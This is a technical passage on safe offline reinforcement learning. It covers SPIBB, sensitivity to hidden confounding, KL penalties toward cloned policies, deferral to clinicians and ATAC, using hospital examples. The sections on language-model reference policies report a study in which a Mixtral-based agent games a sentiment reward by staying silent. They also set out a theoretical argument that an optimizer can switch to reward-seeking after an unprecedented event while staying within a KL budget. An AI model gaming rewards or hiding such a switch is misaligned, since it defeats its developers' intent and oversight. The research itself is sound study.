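At $\Gamma = 1$ there is no hidden confounding. In the severity example, the doctors withhold treatment from 50% of all patients, from 70% of those who would survive without it and from 20% of those who would die without it. The odds of withholding treatment are therefore 1, 2.33 and 0.25. The overall odds are 4 times the odds for patients who would die without treatment, so $\Gamma$ has to be at least 4 to allow for how the doctors actually decide.

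The limit on the odds becomes a limit on importance weights. Patient $i$ would normally get the weight $\tilde W_i = 1/\tilde e_{T_i}(X_i)$, where $X_i$ is the record and $T_i$ the treatment received. The true weight must lie between $1 + (\tilde W_i - 1)/\Gamma$ and $1 + \Gamma(\tilde W_i - 1)$. For a policy $\pi$ and a baseline $\pi_0$, the worst-case regret is

$$\max_{W}\; \sum_t \frac{\sum_{i:\,T_i=t} W_i\,\big(\pi(t|X_i)-\pi_0(t|X_i)\big)\,Y_i}{\sum_{i:\,T_i=t} W_i}$$

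where $Y_i$ is a loss, so lower is better, and the maximum covers all permitted weights. The program picks the policy with the lowest worst-case regret. To find the maximum for one policy, it sorts the patients within each treatment by their contribution to the regret, gives the lowest possible weight to those below a cutoff and the highest to those above, and searches for the worst cutoff.

The baseline has zero regret, so the minimum is never positive if the program may choose the baseline. Kallus and Zhou prove that if $\Gamma$ is large enough and every treatment has some minimum probability for every patient, then with high probability the true regret exceeds the minimum by at most a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ patients. If the program estimates $\tilde e$, the bound also includes the average error in $1/\tilde e$, which makes it much more sensitive than SPIBB to errors in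 small probabilities.

In the severity example, with the clone as the baseline and unlimited data, withholding treatment from everyone has a worst-case regret of −0.07 at $\Gamma = 1$, zero at $\Gamma = 1.5$ and +0.17 at $\Gamma = 4$. The program therefore makes this harmful change if the user sets $\Gamma$ below 1.5, and otherwise keeps the clone. But the clone saves 65% of patients, while the doctors save 77%. The guarantee is relative to a baseline that uses only the record, so it doesn't ensure that the new policy is as good as the doctors.

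More data makes the estimate of worst-case regret more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the true regret. That would take a smaller $\Gamma$, which the data can't justify. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), policymakers also choose the parameter from their prior beliefs. Kallus and Zhou suggest choosing $\Gamma$ by leaving out each recorded variable in turn and measuring how much the estimated odds of treatment change. This works only if no hidden variable affects treatment more than the recorded ones do, and the severity sign might well affect it more.

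### The hormone therapy test

Kallus and Zhou tested their method on data from the Women's Health Initiative, which ran an observational study and a randomized trial of hormone therapy after menopause at the same time. The observational study suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%. In the trial, heart disease rose so much among the treated women that the researchers stopped that arm early. One common explanation is that women who chose the therapy also exercised more and ate better.

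In the 2019 revision of the paper, the program learned from data on 48,458 women in the observational study and was evaluated on 13,594 women in the trial. The loss was systolic blood pressure minus a bonus for treatment, which represented the treatment's other benefits. The baseline was to treat nobody, so the evaluation did not test whether the program improved on the doctors' decisions. With a bonus of 0.93, the regret in the trial varied with $\Gamma$ as follows, where negative numbers are improvements.

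| $\Gamma$ | Regret against treating nobody |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | +0.24 |
| 1.13 | +0.08 |
| 1.15 | −0.21 |
| 1.20 | −0.47 |
| 1.25 | −0.13 |
| 1.28 | +0.02 |
| 1.35 | +0.08 |

With almost no allowance for confounding, the learned policy did harm. With a moderate allowance it improved on the baseline, and with a larger one it did about as well as treating nobody. Two standard methods that assume no hidden confounding also produced policies that did worse than the baseline. When Kallus and Zhou left out recorded variables one at a time, most of the odds ratios fell between 0.8 and 1.2, except for variables such as age, which supports a $\Gamma$ of about 1.2.

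The improvement is small, though, and may be partly noise. If the outcome is the raw blood pressure, about 130, and the policy treats a fifth of the women, the standard error of the evaluation is about 1 by a rough calculation, twice the largest gain. The robust policy also did worse at some other bonuses. With a bonus of 1.21, which makes treatment more attractive, the robust policy at $\Gamma = 1.15$ did 0.48 worse than treating nobody. When the bonus was very large, ignoring the confounding worked better than guarding against it, because the robust method treated too few women.

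### Many decisions in a row

Hidden confounding is harder to limit when a patient needs many decisions, because the weights multiply. If every recorded treatment has an estimated probability of 0.5 and $\Gamma$ is 1.5, the highest permitted weight for one decision is 1.5 times the lowest. Over 20 decisions, the ratio grows to about 3,300.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes analyses of sepsis care and of a trial with autistic children. Comparisons between policies remained conclusive up to a $\Gamma$ above 5 when hidden confounding affected only one decision, but stopped being informative at about 1.5 when it affected every decision. *Confounding-robust Policy Evaluation In Infinite-horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) derives the tightest possible bounds on a policy's value over an unlimited number of decisions. The method evaluates a given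 policy, so a hospital could use it to check a policy trained with SPIBB before putting that policy into practice.

Much of the newest work still deals with single decisions. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses the same sensitivity model as the 2018 paper. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) also models one decision per person, despite the term "reinforcement learning" in its title.

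*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) does address sequences. It treats the confounded records as too unreliable for training a final policy, so it uses them, through a "causal Bellman equation", only to add hints to the rewards of a program that then learns by trial and error. This may suit a robot, but not safe policy improvement, where the program can't try anything out.

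*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises users not to trust an evaluation with a wide sensitivity range until they have collected data that resolve the confounding. In the severity example, that means recording the sign. A clone that uses the sign matches the doctors' 77%, and a policy that treats every severe patient and no mild ones saves 80%. More records that include the sign would help the program find that policy.

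## What happens when a neural imitation serves as the constraint?

SPIBB copies the estimated baseline only where records are scarce. Many deep-learning methods for fixed datasets instead train a neural clone of the logging policy and penalize the new policy for diverging from it, regardless of how many records a state has. Errors in the clone can then affect every decision. Developers use the same kind of penalty to keep language models close to human text, where a strong optimizer can turn a clone's small errors into frequent behavior.

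### A penalty that ignores counts

The usual measure of divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi_b) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\hat\pi_b(a|s)}$$

It is zero if the two policies agree and infinite if the new policy uses an action to which the clone gives no probability. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine several methods of this type in a framework called BRAC. With KL as the measure, it maximizes

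$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\Big(R(s_t,a_t) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\hat\pi_b(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the price of diverging. For a single decision, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to $\hat\pi_b(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. The table applies this rule to the hospital example, with the count estimate as the clone.

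| Treatment | Count | Estimated value | Estimated baseline | SPIBB | KL penalty, α = 0.1 | KL penalty, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| B | 8 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| C | 2 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| D | 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weak penalty gives treatment C to more than half of future patients based on evidence from two patients. The strong penalty limits the use of C but also leaves 43% of patients on A, although 18 records support moving them to B. No value of $\alpha$ reproduces SPIBB's policy, because a penalty weak enough to eliminate A moves nearly all patients to C.

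The count estimate at least keeps D at zero, whereas a neural network normally gives every treatment some probability. Suppose the clone gives D its true probability of 0.05, and a second network, which estimates values, estimates D's value as 1.0 with no records of D. With the other three treatments at their true probabilities and $\alpha = 0.1$, the program would give D to 43% of patients.

The formula applies a penalty in every state the new policy visits, but during training BRAC can compute the penalty only at recorded states because it cannot visit others. If the trained policy later takes a patient into an unfamiliar state, its behavior there depends on how its network generalizes, whereas SPIBB would fall back on the estimated baseline.

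A penalty is also weaker than a constraint. Wu and colleagues reran BEAR, an earlier method that automatically raises the penalty weight until the divergence falls below a limit. The weight kept rising throughout training, which means the policy almost never met the limit. A fixed weight, tuned in the simulator, did slightly better. Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna (2021) prove in *BRAC+* that the estimated values can still diverge under such a penalty, and add a second penalty to control them.

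Even a hard limit on the distance from a clone can fail, as *RAMAC* (2025) points out for methods that adjust a cloned action by a bounded amount. If doctors give either 0 mg or 10 mg of a drug and the program may change the cloned dose by 2 mg, it can prescribe 8 mg, which no doctor ever gave. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) clones the logging policy with a diffusion model, a type of network that can represent a distribution with several separate peaks, and treats actions that the model reconstructs badly as unfamiliar. Instead of applying a uniform penalty, it uses a learned model of the environment to penalize only the unfamiliar actions that look harmful. The protection therefore depends on predictions about actions with few or no records, and SPIBB tries to avoid relying on such predictions.

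Some methods pull the new policy directly toward the recorded actions, without training a clone. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) shows that TD3+BC, a popular method of this kind, in effect pulls the policy toward the average recorded action. If the recorded doses are 0 mg and 10 mg in equal numbers, it pulls the policy toward 5 mg, which is the same mistake a single-peaked clone makes.

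Performance also depended on the strength of the pull. Across nine datasets of simulated robot movement, TD3+BC averaged 66.6 points over the strongest settings, 41.9 over an intermediate range and 19.3 over the weakest. Taking four smaller steps, each anchored to the policy from the previous step, raised the intermediate score to 79.9. In a matched comparison, though, updating the anchor at each step did no better on average than keeping it fixed.

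### How well the clones perform

In the helicopter task, the neural clone did clearly worse than the logging policy. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained clones on 21 datasets and compared each clone's return with the average return in its data. The clone was worse on 11 datasets, about equal on five and better on five. In the examples below, a score near 1 means expert performance or success on every attempt.

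| Dataset | Trajectories | Return in the data | Return of the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 2,039 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 2,191 | 0.83 | 1.08 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 3,214 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Pen rotation by a robot hand | 846 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Door opening by a robot hand | 82 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Moving an object with a robot hand | 36 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Clones can outperform the average trajectory in mixed data, probably in part because better trajectories supply more records. A hopping robot that stays upright longer produces more decisions to imitate, while the average counts every trajectory equally. But on the door task, all 82 recorded attempts succeeded and the clone never did, so a program that falls back on this clone everywhere would never open the door.

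These clones always choose the same action in the same state, so the results don't transfer directly to the action probabilities that SPIBB needs. The results do show that cloning a policy from good records doesn't guarantee a good fallback.

Clones can also get worse as data accumulate. In *AWAC*, Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) studied programs that learn first from a fixed dataset and then by acting. Once the program starts acting, the clone has to imitate a growing mixture of old and new behavior. In a simulation of a running robot, the clone's fit worsened during this stage, and a method constrained by such a clone hardly improved. A hospital that retrains on its own program's decisions could have the same problem.

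Their algorithm, AWAC, imitates the recorded actions directly instead of fitting an explicit clone, and weights each action by $e^{A(s,a)/\lambda}$, where $A$ is the action's estimated advantage over the current policy's average. In the hospital example, $\lambda = 0.1$ produces exactly the policy in the table's α = 0.1 column, because the recorded shares take the place of the clone. AWAC therefore avoids the error from a badly fitted clone network but is still subject to the sampling error in those shares.

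### Overconfidence away from the data

For continuous actions such as doses, a clone often predicts a mean $\mu_0$ and a variance $\sigma_0^2$. If the new policy's mean is $\mu$, the KL penalty contains the term

$$\frac{(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}$$

Suppose the clone predicts 5 mg and the new policy prescribes 7 mg. This term is 2 if the standard deviation is 1 mg and 200 if it is 0.1 mg, so the smaller standard deviation makes the pull toward 5 mg 100 times as strong.

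Training fits the clone's variance only at recorded states. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that the variance fell almost to zero elsewhere in their simulations. The penalty then forces the new policy toward the clone's mean, which is a poor guess there.

One experiment isolated the effect of the clone's variance by giving the clone a fixed mean that earned 60% of the optimal return and setting its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. Smaller variances led to larger gradients, less stable training and lower returns. Variances below 0.001 caused numerical overflow.

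Their solution is a Gaussian process, which predicts from the similarity between a new state and the recorded ones, so its variance grows with distance from the data. They tested it on the door task by combining the same mean predictions with different variances. The mean predictions alone succeed about 80% of the time. Training with the Gaussian process variance raised the success rate to nearly 100%. With neural network variances, the success rate never exceeded 20%, even though some tests used ensembles and all kept the variance above about 0.01.

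That mean came from a Gaussian process fitted to 25 demonstrations, while the neural clone of Li and colleagues scored zero on the same task. The datasets differ, but the gap suggests that the type of model matters a lot when there are few demonstrations.

This solution suits a robot that can practice. A large variance far from the data weakens the penalty there, so the robot can explore and learn from its failures. Safe policy improvement needs a strong penalty in those regions, because a hospital wants the program to stay closest to current practice where there are the fewest records.

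When the set of treatments is finite, the error that corresponds to variance collapse is a clone that gives one treatment a probability near 1 for unfamiliar patients. Raghu and colleagues saw such confident mistakes in the sepsis records. SPIBB's training would stay stable because it has no penalty that could explode, but SPIBB would copy the mistake.

### Reference policies for language models

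Developers commonly train a language model first to predict human text and then to earn rewards, with a KL penalty for moving away from the first model. That model is the reference policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the optimum for a text $x$ with reward $r(x)$:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the reference policy, $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1, and the reward already includes the coefficient $\alpha$. This is the same rule as in the hospital table, applied to whole texts instead of treatments.

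The developer can compute $\pi_0$ exactly, so in one sense the baseline is known. But this reference policy is itself an imitation of the people who wrote the text, whose behavior the penalty is supposed to preserve.

Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred, and compares the new model's probabilities with those of a reference model. When the model that wrote the answers is unavailable to serve as the reference, they fit a substitute to the preferred answers only. A hospital would do the equivalent by cloning only the decisions that reviewers preferred. Such a clone may be a good starting point, but staying close to it does not necessarily keep a new policy close to the one that produced the data.

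### How an optimizer can use the clone's doubts

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., 2024) argues that a policy can be close to a clone without being close to the people the clone imitates. Suppose doctors never give treatment D, but the clone gives it 1% of the time and is otherwise accurate. The clone's error, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{doctors}\,\|\,\text{clone})$, is only 0.01. A new policy identical to the clone incurs no penalty, yet its divergence from the doctors, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{doctors})$, is infinite.

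Raising the probability of D also adds little to the penalty. A policy that always gives D incurs a penalty of $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats, for one decision. Over 20 decisions, the penalty would be 92 nats if the clone had no memory. But a language model conditions on the conversation so far, so after a few odd choices it may predict more of the same, in which case the penalty for continuing nearly disappears.

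Their formal result concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the records and gives shorter programs more weight. Take any program that predicts the humans well. A variant makes identical predictions until some event $E$ occurs for the first time and then switches to a policy that pursues the reward. No record from before $E$ can distinguish the two, so the imitator can't rule out the variant. If the switch adds $\Delta$ bits to the program, the variants keep at least a share of about $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's belief. The extra length is

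$$\Delta = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi)$$

$K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for each part, $U$ is the reward to pursue, $v$ is the target value, $\xi$ is the imitator's probability of the history so far, and $d$ is a constant. By the theorem, for any value below the optimum, some policy reaches it after an unprecedented event with a total KL divergence at most proportional to $\Delta$, even if the humans would never act as that policy does.

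More data barely helps, because the amount of data doesn't appear in $\Delta$. More data only makes unprecedented events harder to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

There seem to be no published replies, but the size of the bound is a weak point. A share of $2^{-\Delta}$ corresponds to $0.69\,\Delta$ nats. Cohen and colleagues call $d$ small because it covers only a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. But even 100 bits would be 69 nats, and a total limit of 20 nats allows only about 29 bits. A tight limit on an agent's whole lifetime could therefore still work, as they acknowledge, but it would also leave little room for improvement.

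### The silent teacher

Their experiment used much smaller budgets. They trained an agent on top of Mixtral, a language model, to play a teacher in a chat, while Mixtral itself played the student. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, and the agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation of 256 tokens (words or word fragments).

The agent learned to say nothing. If the student also stays silent, the sentiment score is a neutral 0.5, and because empty turns are short, one conversation can yield many of these rewards. With 20 nats, the agent used most of them in the first few turns, after which Mixtral predicted continued silence. With 10 nats, it did this only part of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo, a separate language model, rated the original model's conversations better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's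 in 85%.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can almost always show a behavior that Mixtral shows in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so they infer that the agent diverges from real teachers by more than 10 nats, though they could not measure this directly. The test shows that a tight budget can fail to preserve ordinary behavior. It doesn't show that policies with very high reward are generally simple, and they discarded one of the four 10-nat agents because that agent earned too little reward.

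A fixed limit on KL divergence per token can hide the problem. Longer conversations with the same total KL budget had a lower average divergence per token. Yet compared with shorter conversations, empty turns were just as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator instead. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted policy and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities sum to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

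Suppose two models of the doctors are plausible, one with probabilities 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 and 0 for the four treatments and the other with 0.45, 0.38, 0.12 and 0.05. The pessimistic imitator uses the lower probability for each treatment, which gives 0.45, 0.38, 0.10 and 0, and leaves the remaining 7% of decisions to the doctor.

If the set contains the true policy, the imitator never overestimates an action's probability. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the true policy. With suitable settings, the set contains the true policy at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. Requests for help also become rare, since the sum of the cubes of the request probabilities over all time is finite.

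The exact imitator cannot be computed, and nobody has tested the proposal with a real model. A group of separately trained clones might approximate the imitator, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the clones might miss the same possibility. In a hospital, the proposal would work much like the algorithm of Sharma and colleagues, which defers to the clinician.

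### Copying an error or amplifying it

Under SPIBB, the optimizer can't amplify a clone's errors in this way, because it can raise the probability only of actions that reach the count threshold. If D is below the threshold and the clone wrongly gives it a probability of 1%, SPIBB keeps it at 1%, however valuable D appears. The error can still do harm, since a patient who needs 20 decisions in that state has an 18% chance of getting D at least once.

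This protection can fail with pseudo-counts, because enough similar patients who received D can raise D's count above the threshold for a patient to whom no doctor would have given it. The optimizer can also send patients into states where the copied errors appear to increase reward.

Soft-SPIBB limits absolute differences in probability instead of KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues show that an unweighted limit of this kind is worse than a KL limit, even with a perfect copy of the trusted policy. Under such a limit, only the actions with the highest estimated value gain probability, and these can include actions that the trusted policy never takes. Soft-SPIBB prevents this for treatment D by giving infinite weight to actions without records. Deep-SPIBB derives its weights from the clone and inherits the clone's errors, so Cohen and colleagues' warning applies to it much more than to the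 original algorithm.

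## Can improvement be guaranteed without estimating the logging policy?

Improvement can be guaranteed without estimating the logging policy if the people who made the logged decisions are still available. A program can hand uncertain cases back to them without knowing how likely they are to choose each action. If they are gone, the program can compare its choices directly with the logged actions, but the guarantee then depends on assumptions about the candidate policies and value estimates that hospital records can't confirm. Conservative Q-Learning, a popular method that fits no model of the logging policy, also has a safe-improvement theorem. But the theorem compares the new policy with the recorded action frequencies instead of the doctors' true policy, so the guarantee still depends on an estimate of the logging policy.

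### Leaving the fallback to people

Decision Points RL, the deferring algorithm of Sharma and colleagues, starts from averages of recorded outcomes. $\hat Q_b(s,a)$ is the mean return of patients from the first time they received treatment $a$ in state $s$, and $\hat V_b(s)$ is the mean return of all patients from their first arrival in $s$. Both describe results under the doctors' care, so the program can calculate them without knowing any probabilities. It then keeps the treatments that have enough records and look at least as good as usual care:

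$$A_{DP}(s) = \{a : N(s,a) \ge N_\wedge \ \text{and}\ \hat Q_b(s,a) \ge \hat V_b(s)\}$$

A state with at least one such treatment is a decision point.

In the hospital example, the mean outcomes are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.9 for C, and the average over all 20 patients is 0.67. A falls below that average and C has only two records, so the program recommends B to every patient in this state. SPIBB would still give some patients C and D, so it needs their probabilities under the logging policy.

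Ignoring the probabilities can mean missing some improvement. If B's mean outcome were 0.62, the overall average would be 0.638, raised by the two successes with C. Neither A nor B would reach that average, so Decision Points RL would leave this state to the doctors. SPIBB with the estimated baseline would move A's share to B and keep C at 0.10, for an estimated mean outcome of 0.648.

The next step is planning. Between two decision points the doctors decide alone, both in the records and after deployment, so the program treats each such stretch as one long step. From the recorded stretches, it computes how often treatment $a$ at decision point $s$ led to $s'$ as the next decision point ($\tilde P$), the average discounted reward on the way ($\tilde R$) and the average discount ($\tilde\gamma$). If the doctors make three decisions of their own in between, the discount is $0.95^4$, or about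 0.81. Policy iteration then looks for the best plan among the permitted treatments:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a \in A_{DP}(s)} \Big[\tilde R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s'|s,a)\,\tilde\gamma(s,a,s')\,\tilde V(s')\Big]$$

where $\tilde V(s')$ is the value of the current plan from $s'$ on. SPIBB's safety proof cuts trajectories into longer steps in a similar way, but here the algorithm itself works with them, and the recorded stretches replace a formula for the doctors' behavior. As printed, the equations count only stretches that reach another decision point. A death after a patient's last decision point would therefore not affect the plan, unless the programmer treats the end of the stay as a decision point too.

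In all other states, the program outputs DEFER and the doctor decides.

### A bound that doesn't grow with the state space

Sharma and colleagues limit how much worse than the doctors the new policy can be. Except with a probability of at most $\delta$, the shortfall satisfies

$$\rho(\pi_b) - \rho(\pi_{DP}) \le \frac{V_{max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(C(N_\wedge)/\delta\big)}{N_\wedge}}$$

where $C(N_\wedge)$ is the number of state-action pairs with at least $N_\wedge$ records. The proof uses a standard identity, the performance difference lemma:

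$$\rho(\pi) - \rho(\pi_b) = \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\big[Q^{\pi_b}(s,a) - V^{\pi_b}(s)\big]$$

The bracket is the advantage of an action over usual care. Deferred states contribute zero because the doctors still decide there. At a decision point, the recommended treatment looked at least as good as usual care, so its true advantage can fall below zero by at most the error in the two averages. The occupancies sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which gives the factor in front. The proof doesn't use the planning step, so planning errors can reduce the improvement but can't invalidate the guarantee.

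The table compares this bound with the SPIBB bound for a known baseline, at $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.05$. It replaces $C(N_\wedge)$ with its worst case, the total number of state-action pairs. The second row has the dimensions of the sepsis data that Satija and colleagues used.

| | SPIBB | Decision Points RL |
|---|---|---|
| Slack at threshold 7, 50 states and 4 actions | 282 $V_{max}$ | 22 $V_{max}$ |
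| Slack at threshold 7, 750 states and 25 actions | 988 $V_{max}$ | 27 $V_{max}$ |
| Threshold for a slack of $V_{max}$, 50 states and 4 actions | 559,000 | 3,300 |
| Threshold for a slack of 0.1 $V_{max}$, 50 states and 4 actions | 56 million | 332,000 |

Both bounds shrink as $1/\sqrt{N_\wedge}$ and grow with $1/(1-\gamma)$. But SPIBB's bound includes $2^{|S|}$ because its proof requires accurate next-state probabilities, which aren't needed when averaging complete returns.

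Sharma and colleagues illustrate the difference with an action that leads into a "forest" of good states, each with very few records. PQI, a method that lowers the estimated value of rarely seen state-action pairs, avoids the forest and does poorly in the worst runs even with relatively large datasets. The average return after the action can still be estimated reliably, because the action itself has many records.

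$C(N_\wedge)$ appears inside a logarithm, so the bound tightens only a little even when $C(N_\wedge)$ is much smaller than $|S||A|$, a possibility they emphasize. At threshold 7, reducing it from 200 pairs to 20 lowers the slack only from 22 to 18.5, and the bound still permits any possible loss.

### Where the estimate went

The published proof has a gap where it implicitly uses the count estimate in place of the doctors' probabilities. (The argument and the repair below are original reasoning.) The proof treats the recorded treatment choices as fixed and assumes that $\hat V_b(s)$ is then correct on average. But given ten patients on A, eight on B, two on C and none on D, $\hat V_b(s)$ estimates the value of a policy with probabilities 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 and 0, while the doctors' probabilities are 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05.

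The gap is easy to close by applying Hoeffding's inequality to each average separately and treating the doctors' choices as random in $\hat V_b(s)$. If the number of visits is treated as fixed, the slack becomes

$$\frac{V_{max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2|S||A|}{\delta}}$$

In the smaller problem, this raises the slack at threshold 7 from 22 to 32. $N_\wedge$ also has to count patients instead of records, because returns from the same stay aren't independent.

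In Decision Points RL, the error from not knowing the doctors' probabilities therefore affects only decision points, which have at least $N_\wedge$ patients. SPIBB with an estimated baseline incurs this error mainly in the states with the fewest records. If the threshold exceeds every count, Decision Points RL defers everywhere and performs exactly as well as the doctors, while SPIBB would return the clone and its bound would still include the baseline-estimation term.

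A small change to the rule would even remove the slack. Suppose the program recommends a treatment only if $\hat Q_b$ exceeds $\hat V_b$ by more than the possible error in both:

$$\hat Q_b(s,a) - \hat V_b(s) \ge V_{max}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2|S||A|}{\delta}}$$

With probability $1-\delta$, every recommended treatment is then at least as good as usual care, so the new policy is too. With 50 states and four actions, the required margin is 0.6 times $V_{max}$ for 50 patients and 0.1 times $V_{max}$ for about 1,800. With seven patients it exceeds $V_{max}$, so the program always defers. The rule would be very cautious in practice, because a single decision in a long stay rarely changes the expected return by a tenth of its maximum.

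For continuous states, the algorithm averages the returns of all recorded patients within a radius $r$ and picks the treatment with the highest average, without planning further ahead. This adds a loss of $3\epsilon_r$ to the bound, where $\epsilon_r$ limits how much action values differ within the radius. By the performance difference lemma, this loss should be multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$, but the factor is missing from the printed theorem. At $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\epsilon_r = 0.01$, the loss would be 0.6 instead of 0.03.

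### What deferral still requires

The proof applies only if the doctors keep deciding as they did in the records. If they become less attentive once a program handles some of the cases, results in the states deferred to them will no longer match the records.

If nobody is available, a clone has to act in the deferred states. In the blood-pressure records, where the program nearly always deferred, the clone would make almost every decision.

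Deferral protects against hidden information only where the program defers. In the example with the unrecorded severity sign, untreated patients survived more often than average. With enough records, Decision Points RL would therefore make this state a decision point and withhold treatment from everyone, as SPIBB does.

Testing the policy before deployment still requires either a silent trial or the doctors' probabilities, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. But deferral makes the probabilities easier to use. A deferred decision has the same probability under both policies, so its importance sampling weight is exactly 1 whatever that probability is. Only the recommended treatments need an estimated probability, and each of those has at least $N_\wedge$ records. If a stay has 58 decisions and the program defers on 95% of them, only about three weights have to be estimated.

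### Comparing with logged actions instead of probabilities

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do without both the people and an explicit estimate of their policy. Their algorithm, ATAC, judges a candidate policy by its worst plausible comparison with the logged actions. For a value function $f$, which assigns a value to every state-action pair, the comparison is

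$$L(\pi,f) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s)\,f(s,a') - f(s,a)\Big]$$

where $s$ and $a$ come from the records. If the new policy always gives B in the hospital example, the first part is $f(s,B)$. The second part is the average of $f$ over the ten patients on A, eight on B and two on C. The program needs no formula for $\pi_b$, because the actions in the records are already samples from it.

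To decide which value functions are plausible, ATAC measures how badly $f$ contradicts the recorded rewards and transitions:

$$E(\pi,f) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\big(f(s,a) - R(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[f(s',\pi)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $f(s',\pi)$ is the average of $f(s',\cdot)$ under the new policy. For each candidate $\pi$, the program finds the function $f^\pi$ that minimizes $L(\pi,f) + \beta E(\pi,f)$, and it returns the policy with the highest $L(\pi,f^\pi)$. The constant $\beta \ge 0$ sets how strongly the records restrict $f$.

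Imitation is always a feasible answer. If $\pi = \pi_b$, the two parts of $L$ have the same average for every $f$, so the score is zero even under the worst one. The best policy must therefore score at least zero. A score of at least zero implies an improvement, because

$$(1-\gamma)\big(\rho(\pi)-\rho(\pi_b)\big) = L(\pi,Q^\pi) \ge L(\pi,f^\pi) + \beta E(\pi,f^\pi) \ge L(\pi,f^\pi)$$

The equality is another form of the performance difference lemma. The first inequality holds because the true value function $Q^\pi$ is one of the candidates for $f$ and is consistent with the environment, so the minimizing function can't score higher than $Q^\pi$.

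Cheng and colleagues call this approach relative pessimism. The more common approach, absolute pessimism, minimizes the estimated value of the new policy alone and guarantees improvement only for well-chosen settings, whereas the inequality above holds for every $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$, the program does not use rewards and only imitates the records.

### The price of the comparison

With limited data, the average over logged actions again contains the count estimate. If states repeat, the second part of $L$ weights each treatment by its recorded share, so the policy that scores exactly zero under every $f$ is $\hat\pi_b$ and not $\pi_b$. The finite-sample theorem covers this error:

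$$\rho(\pi_b) - \rho(\pi) \le O\left(\frac{V_{max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}} + \frac{\beta V_{max}^2\, d}{(1-\gamma)N}\right) + \varepsilon_{opt}$$

$N$ is now the number of recorded decisions, $\varepsilon_{opt}$ is the error left by the optimizer, and $d$ grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies and value functions. The logarithm of the number of policies also appears in the bound by Foster and colleagues for a clone, and was about 604 in the earlier calculation for 50 states and four actions. If the hidden constant is 1, returns are at most 1, and the value functions add nothing to $d$, reducing the first term to 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.95$ would still take about 24 million records.

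The theorem also assumes that the records are independent draws from the doctors' discounted occupancy. Thousands of decisions about the same patient don't satisfy this. The candidate policies must include the doctors' policy, and the candidate value functions must include $Q^\pi$ for every candidate policy. The optimizer also has to solve a game in which every change of policy changes the worst value function. Cheng and colleagues say they know of an efficient method with a guarantee only when the value functions are linear and the policies belong to one particular class. In their experiments they use an ordinary neural network optimizer, which has no such guarantee.

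They tested ATAC on 24 datasets of simulated robots. The table shows some of the results, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. Each ATAC score is the median of ten runs.

| Dataset | Logged behavior | Plain clone | ATAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 6.6 | 89.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 14.9 | 11.8 | 102.5 |
| Pen rotation, expert program | 105.7 | 85.1 | 136.2 |
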